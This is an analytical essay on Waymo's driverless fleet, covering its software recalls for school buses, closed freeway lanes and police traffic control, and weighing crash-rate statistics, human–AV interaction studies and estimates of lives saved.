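Waymo can also correct every car at once, whereas when a human driver gets a ticket for passing a school bus, at best that one driver learns from it. American manufacturers have to report a recall to NHTSA when they find a safety defect, but Waymo owns its cars and can send them new software without waiting for owners to visit a garage.

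The number of incidents that a fault causes before the company repairs it is roughly

N = rMT,

where r is how often the fault shows itself per mile, M is the fleet's weekly mileage and T is the number of weeks until the last car has the repair. A fault that appears once every million miles would cause 32 incidents in eight weeks at Waymo's pace of 4 million miles a week. With five times as many cars it would cause 160, unless the company finished the repair in 11 days. A bigger fleet does meet the fault sooner, but engineers still need time to find the cause and test a correction. They can't rush the testing either, because an update can bring new faults with it, as the school bus case shows.

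### School buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, and wait until the arm folds back. Waymo had designed its cars to do this, and also to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. In August 2025 it changed how the software predicts what other road users will do, and most of the fleet had the new version by mid-September. A car waiting for a school bus could now calculate that it was holding the bus up and drive on to clear the way, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

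The older feature had not caused this behaviour before the update, so engineers who tested the two parts separately might have found nothing wrong. A test that ended once the car had stopped for the bus would also have missed the problem, because the error occurred while the car was waiting. In the recall report, Waymo explains the fault but not why its tests missed it.

In the first known case, on 22 September, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then carried on while the stop arm was still out. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of media reports (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo's engineers found the cause that month, and the company updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first case. By then police and school districts had issued 12 citations that Waymo linked to the fault,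 though no car had hit anyone.

Government Technology reported that a Waymo car had passed a school bus moments after a student crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. The school district in Austin complained that Waymo's updates were "clearly not working as intended". Texas authorities asked the company to suspend service in school districts. Waymo agreed to file a recall but refused to suspend service because it believed its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

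The violations continued. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. The car sent remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and a worker in Michigan answered "No". The car then drove past two extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) adds that five ordinary passenger vehicles also passed the bus during that stop.

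The November update could not have prevented this, because it dealt with cars that moved off to avoid blocking a bus. The wrong answer was one person's mistake, but the whole fleet shared the design that let a car act on that answer while red lights flashed in front of it.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query (RQ26006) into whether the fix was adequate. It covers 2,895 vehicles, nearly three-quarters of those Waymo owns, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). In its notice, NHTSA cites "a large number of reported incidents" and says most of those it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when the last car received the update. The agency is keeping the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Claims Journal's *US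 Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the school districts counted 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta.

The fix may have reduced the number of incidents per week even though most incidents came after it. The faulty version was in general use for about nine school weeks before the last car got the update, and about 35 school weeks passed between then and the query. If NHTSA's incidents span that whole period, the weekly number could have fallen by almost three-quarters and most of them would still have come after the fix. The fleet also grew in that time. Still, the timing shows that Waymo was wrong in December to consider the problem solved.

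Waymo told reporters that it had received no citations since March. This may mean that the cars now wait properly, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a car is cited only if a camera or police officer catches it. Unlike outsiders, NHTSA can check the claim against Waymo's own recordings.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, after years of driving on California freeways without public passengers. By the spring of 2026, its cars were entering construction zones.

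| Date in 2026 | Where | Waymo cars or incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | Phoenix | 1 car passed ramp-closure signs |
| 19 April | Phoenix | 5 more did the same |
| 18 May | San Francisco Bay Area | 7 cars drove between cones into closed lanes |
| 1 October to 6 November | Includes US 101 near Burlingame | 8 closed-lane incidents |
| 9 November | Not published | 3 more |

The spring figures come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and the autumn figures come from Waymo's later recall documents, as reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

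Waymo gave two causes for the spring incidents. Some cars failed to recognise the construction zone. In others, the software gave too much weight to avoiding a different hazard on the freeway and treated the closed lane as the better choice. A car with this second fault could have driven between the cones even if it had detected all of them.

Years of freeway testing had not prevented this. The test cars may not have met these combinations of cones and traffic, or the specialists on board may have taken over before the software could go wrong. Waymo has not said whether either happened.

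Waymo restricted freeway driving after the April incidents, made some changes, and restricted it again after the problems with the seven cars in May. In June it recalled 3,871 vehicles. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority relative to other hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one. Freeway service began to resume on 25 June.

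The remedy did not work well enough. Waymo's cars had 13 incidents in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The rate per freeway mile may still have fallen, because the fleet had grown and Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring. Waymo's published safety comparison excludes freeways, so outsiders cannot calculate the rate.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles removed freeways from Waymo's permit on 11 November, calling the driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The restriction became public six days later. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas that had them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The company described the episodes as "largely isolated incidents" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From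 California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). That description is hard to accept, because three cars drove into the same closure on the same day, after a recall for the same behaviour.

On 19 November Waymo filed another recall over closed lanes, covering 4,488 vehicles. The company reported no collisions or injuries, and was still working on a permanent remedy when Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) appeared. Until it has one, the cars stay off freeways unless a trained specialist is on board.

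Waymo had taken a similar approach to floods. It recalled 3,791 vehicles after an empty car came to an impassable flooded stretch of a 40-mph road on 20 April 2026, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*. The fault was that a car might slow for deep water without stopping. As a temporary measure, Waymo updated its maps and tightened the weather limits on its service. Every affected car had those changes by the end of the same day, as NHTSA recorded in its reply. The software still needed a lasting correction. Narrowing the operating conditions is quick because engineers don't have to give the car any new abilities, but it works only if the company can tell in advance where the hazard will be.

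### Police and fire crews

The other recall of 19 November also covered 4,488 vehicles and concerned junctions where police officers direct traffic. It followed a collision in which a Waymo stopped at an officer's direction but did not stay stopped when something briefly blocked the officer from view. The software seems to have treated the instruction as over once the officer was out of sight. A human driver would normally assume that the officer was still there.

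A staged test can easily miss this, because the actor playing the officer usually stands in the open. Waymo distributed the fix quickly and finished updating the cars on 6 November, nearly two weeks before it filed the recall. It is too early to say how well the new version works.

On the day Waymo completed that update, one of its cars came up behind a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, where highway patrol officers were driving slowly across the lanes to hold back the vehicles behind them. The Waymo tried to pass and went briefly onto the shoulder, until an officer swerved in front of it. The car had presumably detected the patrol vehicles, since it was steering around them, but it had not recognised that they were closing the road. The June recall had improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles where the software detected a possible construction zone. A traffic break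 needn't involve construction, so that improvement may not have applied.

Fire crews have had trouble with driverless cars for longer. San Francisco's fire department logged more than 50 cases of interference in 2023, when Cruise and Waymo were both expanding there, such as cars stopping in front of stations or driving into streets where crews were working. Stopping is usually the safe choice when a car's software can't interpret a situation, but stopping in front of a fire engine can delay help for somebody else. The company's crash rate would not include that harm, even if someone died because of the delay.

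### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco. Traffic lights went out across much of the city, and Waymo's cars stopped at junctions and blocked other traffic. The company suspended its service that evening.

The software already treated a junction with dead traffic lights as a four-way stop, and Waymo reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm what it had detected, and so many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind. This weakness appeared only when hundreds of signals failed together, because in a test with one car and one dark signal, a worker would have answered within seconds.

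A simple model shows how suddenly such a system can jam. Suppose that 20 workers are free to answer, each answer takes a minute, and every car drives for three minutes between dark junctions and asks for help at each one. The workers can give 20 answers a minute, which is enough for 80 cars. With more cars than that, the time each spends stopped at a junction is

s = n/20 − 3 minutes,

where n is the number of cars.

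| Cars asking for help | Minutes stopped at each junction |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1 |
| 100 | 2 |
| 200 | 7 |
| 400 | 17 |

In the model, doubling the fleet from 50 to 100 cars delays each car by an extra minute, and doubling it again to 200 adds five more. These numbers are invented, and the real cars did not request help at every junction, but the model shows how staffing that is more than enough on a normal day can fail in an emergency. Waymo's ratio in February 2026, one worker for every 43 cars, is enough only if the cars need help at different times.

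Waymo responded by giving the cars information about power cuts, so that they could cross dark junctions with fewer requests for confirmation. This addresses the cause better than hiring more staff would, but if a car misreads a junction, a person is less likely to check its decision. An earthquake might also cut the data links to the remote staff, and the cars would then have to manage without their help.

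### Whether crash rates reveal such faults in time

The Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents the states' highway safety offices, argued in *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often Than Human Drivers* (2026) that IIHS's comparison of Waymo with human drivers is the right kind of evidence. GHSA's chief executive, Jonathan Adkins, said that people should judge the technology by consistent data over millions of miles, and warned against overreacting to "a single viral video". He added that Americans expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting more than 36,000 deaths a year from human driving.

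Adkins is right about the cars' overall effect on the safety of city streets. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo's cars would have about 140 injury crashes a year at their present rate, compared with about 780 at Waymo's human benchmark. No plausible number of illegal passes would cancel out that difference.

By the same arithmetic, the crash rate is a poor way to find a particular fault. If the school bus problem led to one badly injured child a year, the annual total would rise from about 140 to 141, and nobody could distinguish the increase from chance. The lack of collisions so far is not very reassuring either. The districts in Austin and Atlanta recorded 25 violations, with no reports of a child being hurt. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, 25 harmless passes rule out only a chance of injury above about 11% per pass. If the true chance were one in 1,000, which would be alarming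 for a car passing a school bus, 25 passes would still have a 97.5% chance of causing no injury.

A video of one Waymo passing a school bus also shows what the software in thousands of cars can do in those conditions, although not how often it happens. There is almost nothing to learn about other people from a video of one human driver doing the same. NHTSA's first school bus investigation began with a video from Atlanta. The federal crash-reporting order would not have alerted the agency, because passing a child without contact is not a crash.

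Shared faults weaken the statistics in another way. The confidence intervals for Waymo's crash rates assume that crashes happen independently, but its 13 freeway incidents in the spring fell on only three days. When events come in groups of sizes s₁, s₂ and so on, they carry about as much information about the underlying rate as

(s₁ + s₂ + …)²/(s₁² + s₂² + …)

independent events. For groups of one, five and seven this is 169/75, or between two and three. Waymo's injury crashes on city streets are probably much closer to independent, since most involve a different road user in a different place. But a good average over several years cannot exclude one very bad night, when many cars make the same mistake at speed.

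Critics who cite counts of Waymo's violations rarely say how often human drivers do the same thing. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January were not Waymo's. If the company suspended its service near schools, some of its passengers would travel with drivers who also pass buses. Waymo's safety board considered how often people commit this violation before deciding on the recall, but the recall report contains no figures. A fair comparison would use violations per stopped bus. Waymo could probably calculate its own rate from its cars' recordings, and cameras on school buses could supply the rate for other drivers.

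Even if Waymo's rate turned out to be lower, it would be reasonable to hold the company to a stricter standard here, because it can correct or restrict every car within weeks, and sometimes within a day. A city can't do that with human drivers. California used this advantage when it ordered the cars off freeways, where they had repeatedly driven into construction zones, but let them keep running on city streets, where the evidence for their safety is good.

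## How automated and human drivers affect each other's crashes

Most crashes involve more than one road user, and for now nearly all the other road users a driverless car meets are human. Its crash record therefore depends on how those people behave, and they may behave differently around a driverless car.

### Who runs into whom

Human drivers as a group rear-end others as often as they are rear-ended, because each crash has one driver in each role. In the cities that Teoh and colleagues studied, each happened 0.43 times per million miles. At that rate, Waymo's 50 million driverless miles would have included about 22 crashes of each kind. Waymo's cars rear-ended another vehicle twice, 91% less often than human drivers did. Other drivers rear-ended a Waymo 13 times, 40% less often than they rear-ended each other, but the 95% confidence interval, from 65% less often to 3% more often, narrowly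 includes no difference.

The imbalance extends beyond rear-end crashes. The same researchers judged 159 crashes of Level 4 vehicles to be police-reportable, counting every company and including supervised tests. The automated vehicle was the striking party in only 22 of them, and in three of the 20 crashes that involved a pedestrian, cyclist, scooter rider or motorcyclist. The striking party is not necessarily to blame, however, since a car that pulls out in front of somebody may be the one that gets hit.

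Jang's study, which doesn't require mileage data, reached a similar result. He started with 828 crashes from 2021 to 2024 in the federal reports. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the ratio of driverless cars that struck another vehicle to those that were struck was 0.121 (confidence interval 0.05 to 0.23), compared with 1 for human drivers. The ratio stayed between about 0.08 and 0.15 under other definitions of a reportable crash. Jang determined which vehicle struck the other from the recorded points of contact, not from his language model's reading of the companies' accounts.

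This method uses the number of times a car is struck as a stand-in for how much it drives. If automated cars braked in a way that got them hit more often, the ratio of striking to struck crashes would make them look better than they are. Waymo's mileage suggests that the ratio instead makes its cars look worse than they are. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars were the striking vehicle in two crashes and the struck vehicle in 13, a ratio of 0.15, but their striking rate per mile was only 0.09 times the human rate. The ratio is higher because other drivers also hit Waymo's cars less often per mile.

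Jang's finding that few driverless-car crashes involve a single vehicle is firmer than his finding that few involve a turn across another vehicle's path. The language model put too many crashes in the single-vehicle category, so correcting its errors makes that share even smaller. The federal reports do not record which way the vehicles were heading, so Jang could not check the turning crashes directly and instead counted every crash in which either vehicle was turning left or making a U-turn. Even by that broad count, driverless cars had a smaller share of turning crashes than human drivers in most comparisons, but not after he weighted the human crashes to match the conditions in which automated cars drive. The mix of crash types also cannot show how often the cars crash, because a fleet with twice as many crashes of every type would have the same mix.

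### Whether careful braking invites rear-end crashes

Researchers who read California's early crash reports worried that automated cars were getting hit from behind because they drove unlike people. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (Palit, Kumarasamy and Osman, 2025) reviews several of these studies. In one study of 26 crashes, rear-end collisions were the most common type. Another, of 260 crashes, concluded that the cars were more vulnerable to rear-end collisions in automated mode than under manual control.

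Rear-end crashes can make up a large share of a car's crashes because it has few of other kinds. In the IIHS data, two-vehicle crashes in which the car was hit from behind made up 20% of Waymo's crashes and 11% of human drivers', although Waymo's rate of such crashes was lower.

Abrupt braking can cause a crash from behind. Suppose two cars are travelling at 40 mph, or 18 metres per second, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react. If the front car slows by 7 metres per second every second and the driver behind then brakes equally hard, that driver needs a gap of 18 × 1.5 = 27 metres to avoid a collision. If the front car brakes half as hard and the driver behind still brakes at the full rate, about 8 metres is enough. A driver following one second behind has a gap of 18 metres, and so would crash in the first case but not in the second. An automated car that notices a hazard early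 and slows gently therefore reduces its risk of being hit from behind.

Waymo's injury figures are less favourable on this point than the IIHS study. The company reports 88 rear-end injury crashes where its benchmark predicts 169. In about half of the 169, or 85, the human driver would be the one hit from behind. If Waymo's cars were the ones hit in the same share of crashes as in the IIHS study, 13 of 15, they were hit in about 76 of the 88, only 10% fewer than expected. The evidence therefore suggests that Waymo's cars are not hit from behind much more often than other cars, but it does not show that they are hit much less often.

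Jang checked how the cars were moving for signs of odd braking. The driverless car was stationary in 52% of rear-end crashes, compared with 65% for human-driven cars in the same position. He found no sign of bias in this, but the evidence is weak because a car that brakes abruptly may get hit before it has stopped. Police reports also leave open whether driverless cars brake oddly. Metzger (2026), in *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*, reports that a driver who hit a Waymo yielding to a pedestrian in Denver in August 2026 was cited for following too closely. The citation does not show whether the Waymo braked harder than it needed to.

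### Deaths that began with another driver

In January 2025, a car travelling at 98 mph ran into a queue at a red light in San Francisco, killing a passenger in one vehicle, as well as a dog, and injuring several other people. One of the six vehicles struck was an empty Waymo. Shaban reported for NBC Bay Area that this was the first fatal collision in the United States to involve a car with nobody in the driver's seat.

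The Waymo was stopped in the queue and could have done almost nothing. An automated driver would have prevented the death only if it had been driving the speeding car and had kept to the limit.

At about 11:30 p.m. on 7 August 2026, a human-driven car in Dallas hit a man crossing Maple Avenue outside a crosswalk and pushed him into a Waymo coming the other way. He died in hospital. FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo* attributes this account to police, and CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) describes the same sequence. Both vehicles stopped. A car in the Waymo's position might reduce the harm by braking early for a person in the opposite lane, and by staying still afterwards, which the Cruise car in San Francisco failed to do in 2023. The police did not give the Waymo's speed or the time between the two impacts, which are needed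 to judge whether it could have done more.

As long as most drivers are human, such crashes limit what a small automated fleet can achieve.

### How people respond to automated cars

Drivers settle many small conflicts informally. At a four-way stop, one driver may wave another through or edge forward to claim a turn. A pedestrian may try to make eye contact with a driver before stepping out, which isn't possible when a car has no driver. Engineers can program a car to edge forward too. If they make it wait for everyone, other drivers may learn to go first.

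Experiments in driving simulators suggest that people drive differently around automated cars. *Behavioral adaptation in mixed traffic* (2026) put 36 drivers among automated cars that drove defensively and made up 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of the traffic. As that share rose, aggressive drivers more often turned left without yielding, and both aggressive and moderate drivers changed lanes with less room to spare, while defensive drivers did not change their behaviour. *Autonomous and Human-Driven Vehicles Interacting in a Roundabout* (2023) cites an experiment in which the gaps that 95 drivers accepted at junctions without signals depended on whether they could recognise the automated cars and on how those cars drove. *A Cooperative Control Framework for CAV Lane Change* (2020) argues that drivers who know automated cars will tolerate mistakes may follow more closely or send text messages.

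Pedestrians have a similar incentive. Adam Millard-Ball, who studies urban planning, published a game-theory model of it in 2018. In simplified form, a pedestrian gains b by crossing at once instead of waiting, and loses a much larger amount C if the approaching driver fails to yield. If the chance of that is q, stepping out is worthwhile when

b > qC.

A pedestrian who steps out in front of a human driver always takes some risk that the driver won't yield, because the driver may be drunk or looking at a phone. Once people trust automated cars to yield, that risk is close to zero, and stepping out is nearly always better for the pedestrian than waiting. Millard-Ball expected this to slow automated cars down in busy districts and give pedestrians more freedom, which need not mean more injuries.

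Pedestrians who step out in front of cars are in danger if they misjudge the distance or whether a human is driving. With the reaction times and hard braking used earlier, an automated car at 25 mph stops in about 14.5 metres and a human driver in about 26. A pedestrian who has learned to step out 20 metres in front of a Waymo would be safe from it, but a human driver at the same distance would hit them at about 20 mph. So far Waymo reports 93% fewer pedestrian injury crashes than its human benchmark, so if pedestrians have formed this habit, it has not cancelled Waymo's advantage. But that figure would not include pedestrians who got used to automated cars and were then hit by human drivers.

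Drivers may also copy the gaps they see. Automated trucks can travel in platoons, with each truck close behind the next, and earlier simulator studies found that people driving beside such platoons followed other vehicles more closely. A newer experiment found the opposite. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*, had 63 people drive a simulated motorway while automated trucks made up between 20% and 80% of the surrounding traffic. As the share of trucks rose, the time drivers spent less than 1.5 seconds behind the vehicle ahead fell from 28.5% of their following time to 18.1%. This was because they spent more of the drive behind trucks, where they kept longer gaps than behind cars at every share, and not because they had become more careful.

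All of this evidence comes from short sessions, often with students, in which nobody can get hurt. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) notes that no large dataset yet tracks how interactions between people and automated cars change as the share of automated cars changes. San Francisco and Phoenix would be good places to collect one, because residents there have shared the streets with driverless cars for years.

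### Smoother traffic and fewer crashes

Automated cars can also affect drivers who never interact with them directly. In dense traffic, one driver brakes slightly, the next brakes a little harder, and a stop-and-go wave travels backwards along the road. In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) tested whether one car could stop such waves. They put 21 or 22 cars on a circular track 260 metres round and told the drivers to close any gap that opened. Waves appeared each time without any obstacle. One car then switched to driving at about the traffic's average speed, which let it absorb a wave instead of passing it on.

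| How the controlled car drove | Variation in speed | Sharp braking per vehicle-kilometre | Vehicles passing per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, with a target speed from an observer | 81% lower | 8.58 before, 0.12 after | 14% more |
| Trained human driver, with the same kind of target | 50% lower | 9.50 before, 2.27 after | 10% more |
| Software that estimated the target itself | 55% lower | 9.66 before, 2.47 after | 2.5% fewer |

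These are the best results from each run. The software worked best at 7.5 metres a second (17 mph). When the researchers raised its target speed to 8 metres a second, faster than the traffic could flow, the wave came back. The trained driver's success shows that the benefit comes from driving steadily, which does not require automation.

Tests on a single-lane circle leave out lane changes, but on a multi-lane road drivers may cut into the gap that a steady car leaves. In November 2022 researchers tested traffic smoothing with 100 cars on Interstate 24 near Nashville. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) analysed one of those cars, which drove in one of the four lanes. Roadside instruments tracked the surrounding vehicles and recorded smaller swings in speed and smaller differences between vehicles.

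Neither experiment measured crashes. Less sharp braking should give drivers fewer chances to hit the vehicle ahead, but crashes in stop-and-go traffic mostly happen at low speed, and smoother traffic also moves faster. In *Behavioral Analysis and Impact Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, Li, Li and colleagues fitted a model to recordings of Waymo's cars at traffic lights and used it to simulate streets in Madison, Wisconsin. When a high share of vehicles were automated, speeds rose by about 80%, but the number of conflicts, or close encounters between vehicles, roughly tripled.

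### Crashes as the automated share grows

A simple model helps to show when safety would improve in proportion to the automated share. Suppose that vehicles meet at random and a fraction p of them are automated. Let m be the risk of a crash when an automated car meets a human driver, and a the risk when two automated cars meet, both relative to the risk when two human drivers meet. The number of two-vehicle crashes, compared with all-human traffic, is then

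N = (1 − p)² + 2p(1 − p)m + p²a.

When p is small, N is about 1 − 2p(1 − m). Crashes therefore rise at first only if m is above 1, that is, if a mixed encounter is more dangerous than one between two human drivers. Almost all the vehicles Waymo's cars meet have human drivers, so Waymo's present record gives a direct estimate of m. In the IIHS study, its cars' rate of two-vehicle crashes was 0.36 times the human rate. If m is 0.36, a 10% share of such cars would cut two-vehicle crashes by about 12%, and a 20% share by about 24%, so each cut is slightly larger than the cars' share. This assumes that people would keep driving as they do now and that other companies' cars would be as good as Waymo's.

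Some traffic simulations nevertheless find that safety gets worse before it gets better. In *A simulation-based impact assessment of autonomous vehicles in urban networks*, Sadid and Antoniou (2024) simulated the morning rush hour in central Munich. They counted a conflict whenever two vehicles came within 1.5 seconds of colliding at their current speeds. They repeated the count with a shorter limit when the following vehicle was automated, on the grounds that it reacts faster.

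| Automated share | Conflicts with a limit of 1.5 seconds for all | 1.25 seconds for automated followers | 0.75 seconds for automated followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16,455 | 16,455 | 16,455 |
| 40% | 27,661 (68% more) | 17,364 (6% more) | 15,038 (9% fewer) |
| 80% | 17,985 (9% more) | 10,588 (36% fewer) | 6,521 (60% fewer) |
| 100% | 12,413 (25% fewer) | 6,914 (58% fewer) | 2,648 (84% fewer) |

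Changing the limit by a quarter of a second removes nearly all of the increase in conflicts when 40% of vehicles are automated. Sadid and Antoniou attribute the increase to differences between automated and human driving, but their counts suggest that this is only part of the explanation. If vehicles mixed at random, 16% of pairs would be one automated car following another, yet these pairs produced 26% of the conflicts. The simulated automated cars were therefore getting close to each other as well as to human drivers. Human drivers also had about 35% more conflicts per vehicle than in all-human traffic, and a shorter limit for automated cars does not remove that increase.

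The Madison simulation has a similar weakness. Its automated cars sometimes followed as little as 0.55 seconds behind the vehicle ahead, which would be reckless for a person but may be safe for software that brakes sooner. Three times as many conflicts probably does not mean three times as many crashes, because the real cars on which the model is based crash much less than human drivers. Conflict counts are therefore much less useful for comparing people with machines than for comparing similar drivers.

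Other recent simulations disagree about the pattern:

- *Optimizing Multi-Lane Intersection Performance in Mixed Autonomy Environments* (2025) finds no early increase. Safety violations fell by 9% at a 20% share and 13% at 40%, less than in proportion, and the cars could communicate with each other.
- In *Optimizing Autonomous Taxi Deployment for Safety at Skewed Intersections*, crossing conflicts got worse at middling shares where roads met at an angle. At symmetric intersections, those shares were the safest.
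- *Impact of Level 2/3 Automated Driving Technology on Road Work Zone Safety* (2025) covers cars that hand control back to a person. Single-vehicle conflicts fell steadily as their share rose, but for conflicts between vehicles the share mattered less than the amount of traffic and the way drivers took over.

Much of the disagreement comes from the researchers' assumptions. Some assume that automated cars leave long, cautious gaps and others assume short ones, and most assume that people don't change how they drive. *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (2019) instead treats driving as a game in which people can respond to automated cars, and still finds that traffic becomes safer as the automated fleet grows. When automated cars make up no more than a few per cent of traffic, the Waymo record is better evidence than any of these models because it consists of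 real crashes. It provides little evidence about a city where half the cars are automated, for which nearly all the evidence comes from models.

### Separate lanes and communication between vehicles

Reserving a motorway lane for automated vehicles would reduce their encounters with human drivers but leave less room for other traffic. If 5% of vehicles on a three-lane road are automated and get their own lane, the other 95% must share two lanes, which puts over 40% more traffic in each. The automated vehicles also have to cross the ordinary lanes to reach the reserved one. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, some participants drove beside a reserved lane, which began and ended at different points around the ramps, and others drove on a road without one. The researchers detected no effect on following distances or rear-end conflicts, but with only 15 to 17 drivers in each group, they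 could have missed a modest one. *Enhancing Mixed Traffic Flow with Platoon Control and Lane Management* (2025) describes reserved lanes as a common way to limit disturbances in mixed traffic. On city streets, where robotaxis do most of their driving, vehicles would still have to cross paths at junctions and stop for pedestrians.

Communication between vehicles could warn a car of hazards it cannot see. When the girl in Santa Monica ran out from behind a Suburban, a vehicle in the oncoming queue with sensors and a data link could have warned the Waymo before she came into view. But both vehicles in a pair need the equipment, so if a fraction p of vehicles have it, the fraction of pairs that can communicate is p². That is 1% of pairs when a tenth of vehicles have it and 25% when half do. For half of all pairs to communicate, about 71% of vehicles would need it.

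*An Empirical Analysis of Cooperative Perception for Occlusion Risk Mitigation* (2026) similarly estimates that risk falls substantially only after most vehicles have two-way links. It also considers letting ordinary vehicles receive warnings from connected ones. If every driver had a simple receiver, the fraction of useful pairs would rise from p² to p, where p is the share of vehicles that can send warnings. If a tenth of vehicles could send them, the fraction would rise from 1% to 10%. Warnings still depend on drivers responding to them, and one would probably have made little difference to the driver going 98 mph in San Francisco.

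## How quickly the fleet could change and how many lives that would save

Waymo's cars, the country's largest driverless fleet, drive about 4 million miles a week, or 0.21 billion a year. Americans drove 3,324 billion miles in 2025, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Traffic Volume Trends* (2026), so Waymo accounts for about 0.006% of the country's driving. American driving grew by 29.8 billion miles that year, more than 140 times Waymo's annual distance. Waymo (2026) estimates that its cars avoid one crash with a serious injury or death every eight days, or about 45 a year. Most of those crashes would not have been fatal. If the cars' death rate per mile is 80% below the national rate, they prevent about two deaths a year, out of more than 36,000 nationwide.

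### Deaths avoided at larger shares

Suppose automated cars replace a share s of all human driving, and their death rate per mile is lower by a fraction r. The number of deaths they avoid in a year is

A = D × s × r,

where D is the number of deaths there would be without them. If they also drive x extra miles for every human mile they replace, those miles add some deaths back, and

A = D × s × [r − x(1 − r)].

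The table uses the 36,640 American road deaths in 2025. An 80% reduction is close to what Waymo reports for injury crashes. The 50% column is a more cautious guess, because Waymo has had too few fatal crashes to establish a figure for deaths. The columns with extra miles use x = 0.92, the ratio of empty to occupied miles for Waymo's California fleet in the third quarter of 2026.

| Share of human driving replaced | 80% lower death rate | 80% lower, with extra miles | 50% lower death rate | 50% lower, with extra miles |
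|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 290 | 230 | 180 | 15 |
| 10% | 2,900 | 2,300 | 1,800 | 150 |
| 50% | 14,700 | 11,300 | 9,200 | 730 |

American road deaths fell by 2,614 between 2024 and 2025, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025*. That is nearly as many deaths as a 10% share of very safe automated cars would prevent, and the decline happened with almost no automated driving. If deaths keep falling for other reasons, there will be fewer for automated cars to prevent.

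The formula treats every mile as equally dangerous, but rural roads account for 31% of American driving and about 40% of the deaths. An average city mile is therefore about 13% less deadly than the national average, and a fleet that drove only in cities would save correspondingly fewer lives than the table shows. Waymo resumed freeway rides in the summer of 2026 but stopped them again in November, which narrows the range of roads its driverless cars use. Urban roads other than interstates carry 51% of the country's driving, so automated cars could reach a 50% share only by doing nearly all the driving on those roads or by driving elsewhere too.

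The number of lives saved also depends on whose driving the cars replace. About 30% of American road deaths involve a driver over the legal alcohol limit. A robotaxi prevents far more risk when it replaces a drunk driver's trip home from a bar than when it replaces a careful driver's trip to work at noon, and nobody has published figures on how often robotaxis replace each kind of trip.

Another error makes the formula too pessimistic: it counts only the automated car's half of each two-car crash avoided, although avoiding the crash protects the people in both cars. With a 10% share of automated cars, the simple model of vehicles meeting at random gave a 12% cut in two-vehicle crashes, about twice what this formula gives for the same cars.

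### Empty trips and extra journeys

In the third quarter of 2026, 47.9% of Waymo's California miles had no passenger, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter, according to Hubbard's analysis of state data. The fleet drove 18% farther but gave 3% fewer rides. Hubbard suggests that Waymo may have added cars faster than customers, sent cars out to prepare new areas, or spread them less efficiently while freeway service had only partly resumed. The latest figure may not last, since the share of miles with a passenger had earlier risen from 45% to about 58% as the service matured.

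The table's extra-mile columns somewhat overstate the danger of empty cars, which have no occupants who could die in a crash. They also compare robotaxis with private cars, but a robotaxi that replaces an Uber ride also replaces the miles the Uber driver would have driven between customers.

People may travel more when they no longer have to drive. Harb and colleagues (2018) tested this by giving 13 people in the San Francisco Bay Area a free chauffeur for a week to simulate having a self-driving car. The participants could send the chauffeur on errands without them, and their vehicles covered 83% more miles than usual. The trial was too small and short to give a reliable figure, and a free chauffeur may encourage more travel than a car whose owner pays for energy and wear. But an increase in travel is plausible, especially among people who can't drive now. The additional trips would benefit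 them greatly, though they would also add some risk.

When a robotaxi rider would otherwise have taken a bus, the bus usually runs anyway, so the robotaxi adds a vehicle to the road and removes none. Waymo says it gives some Bay Area riders credit for connecting its rides with public transport, but it has not published how many of its customers have stopped using buses and trains. The nearest evidence comes from human-driven services. In a 2017 survey of seven American cities, Clewlow and Mishra of the University of California, Davis, estimated that for 49% to 61% of ride-hail trips, people would otherwise have walked, cycled, taken public transport or stayed at home.

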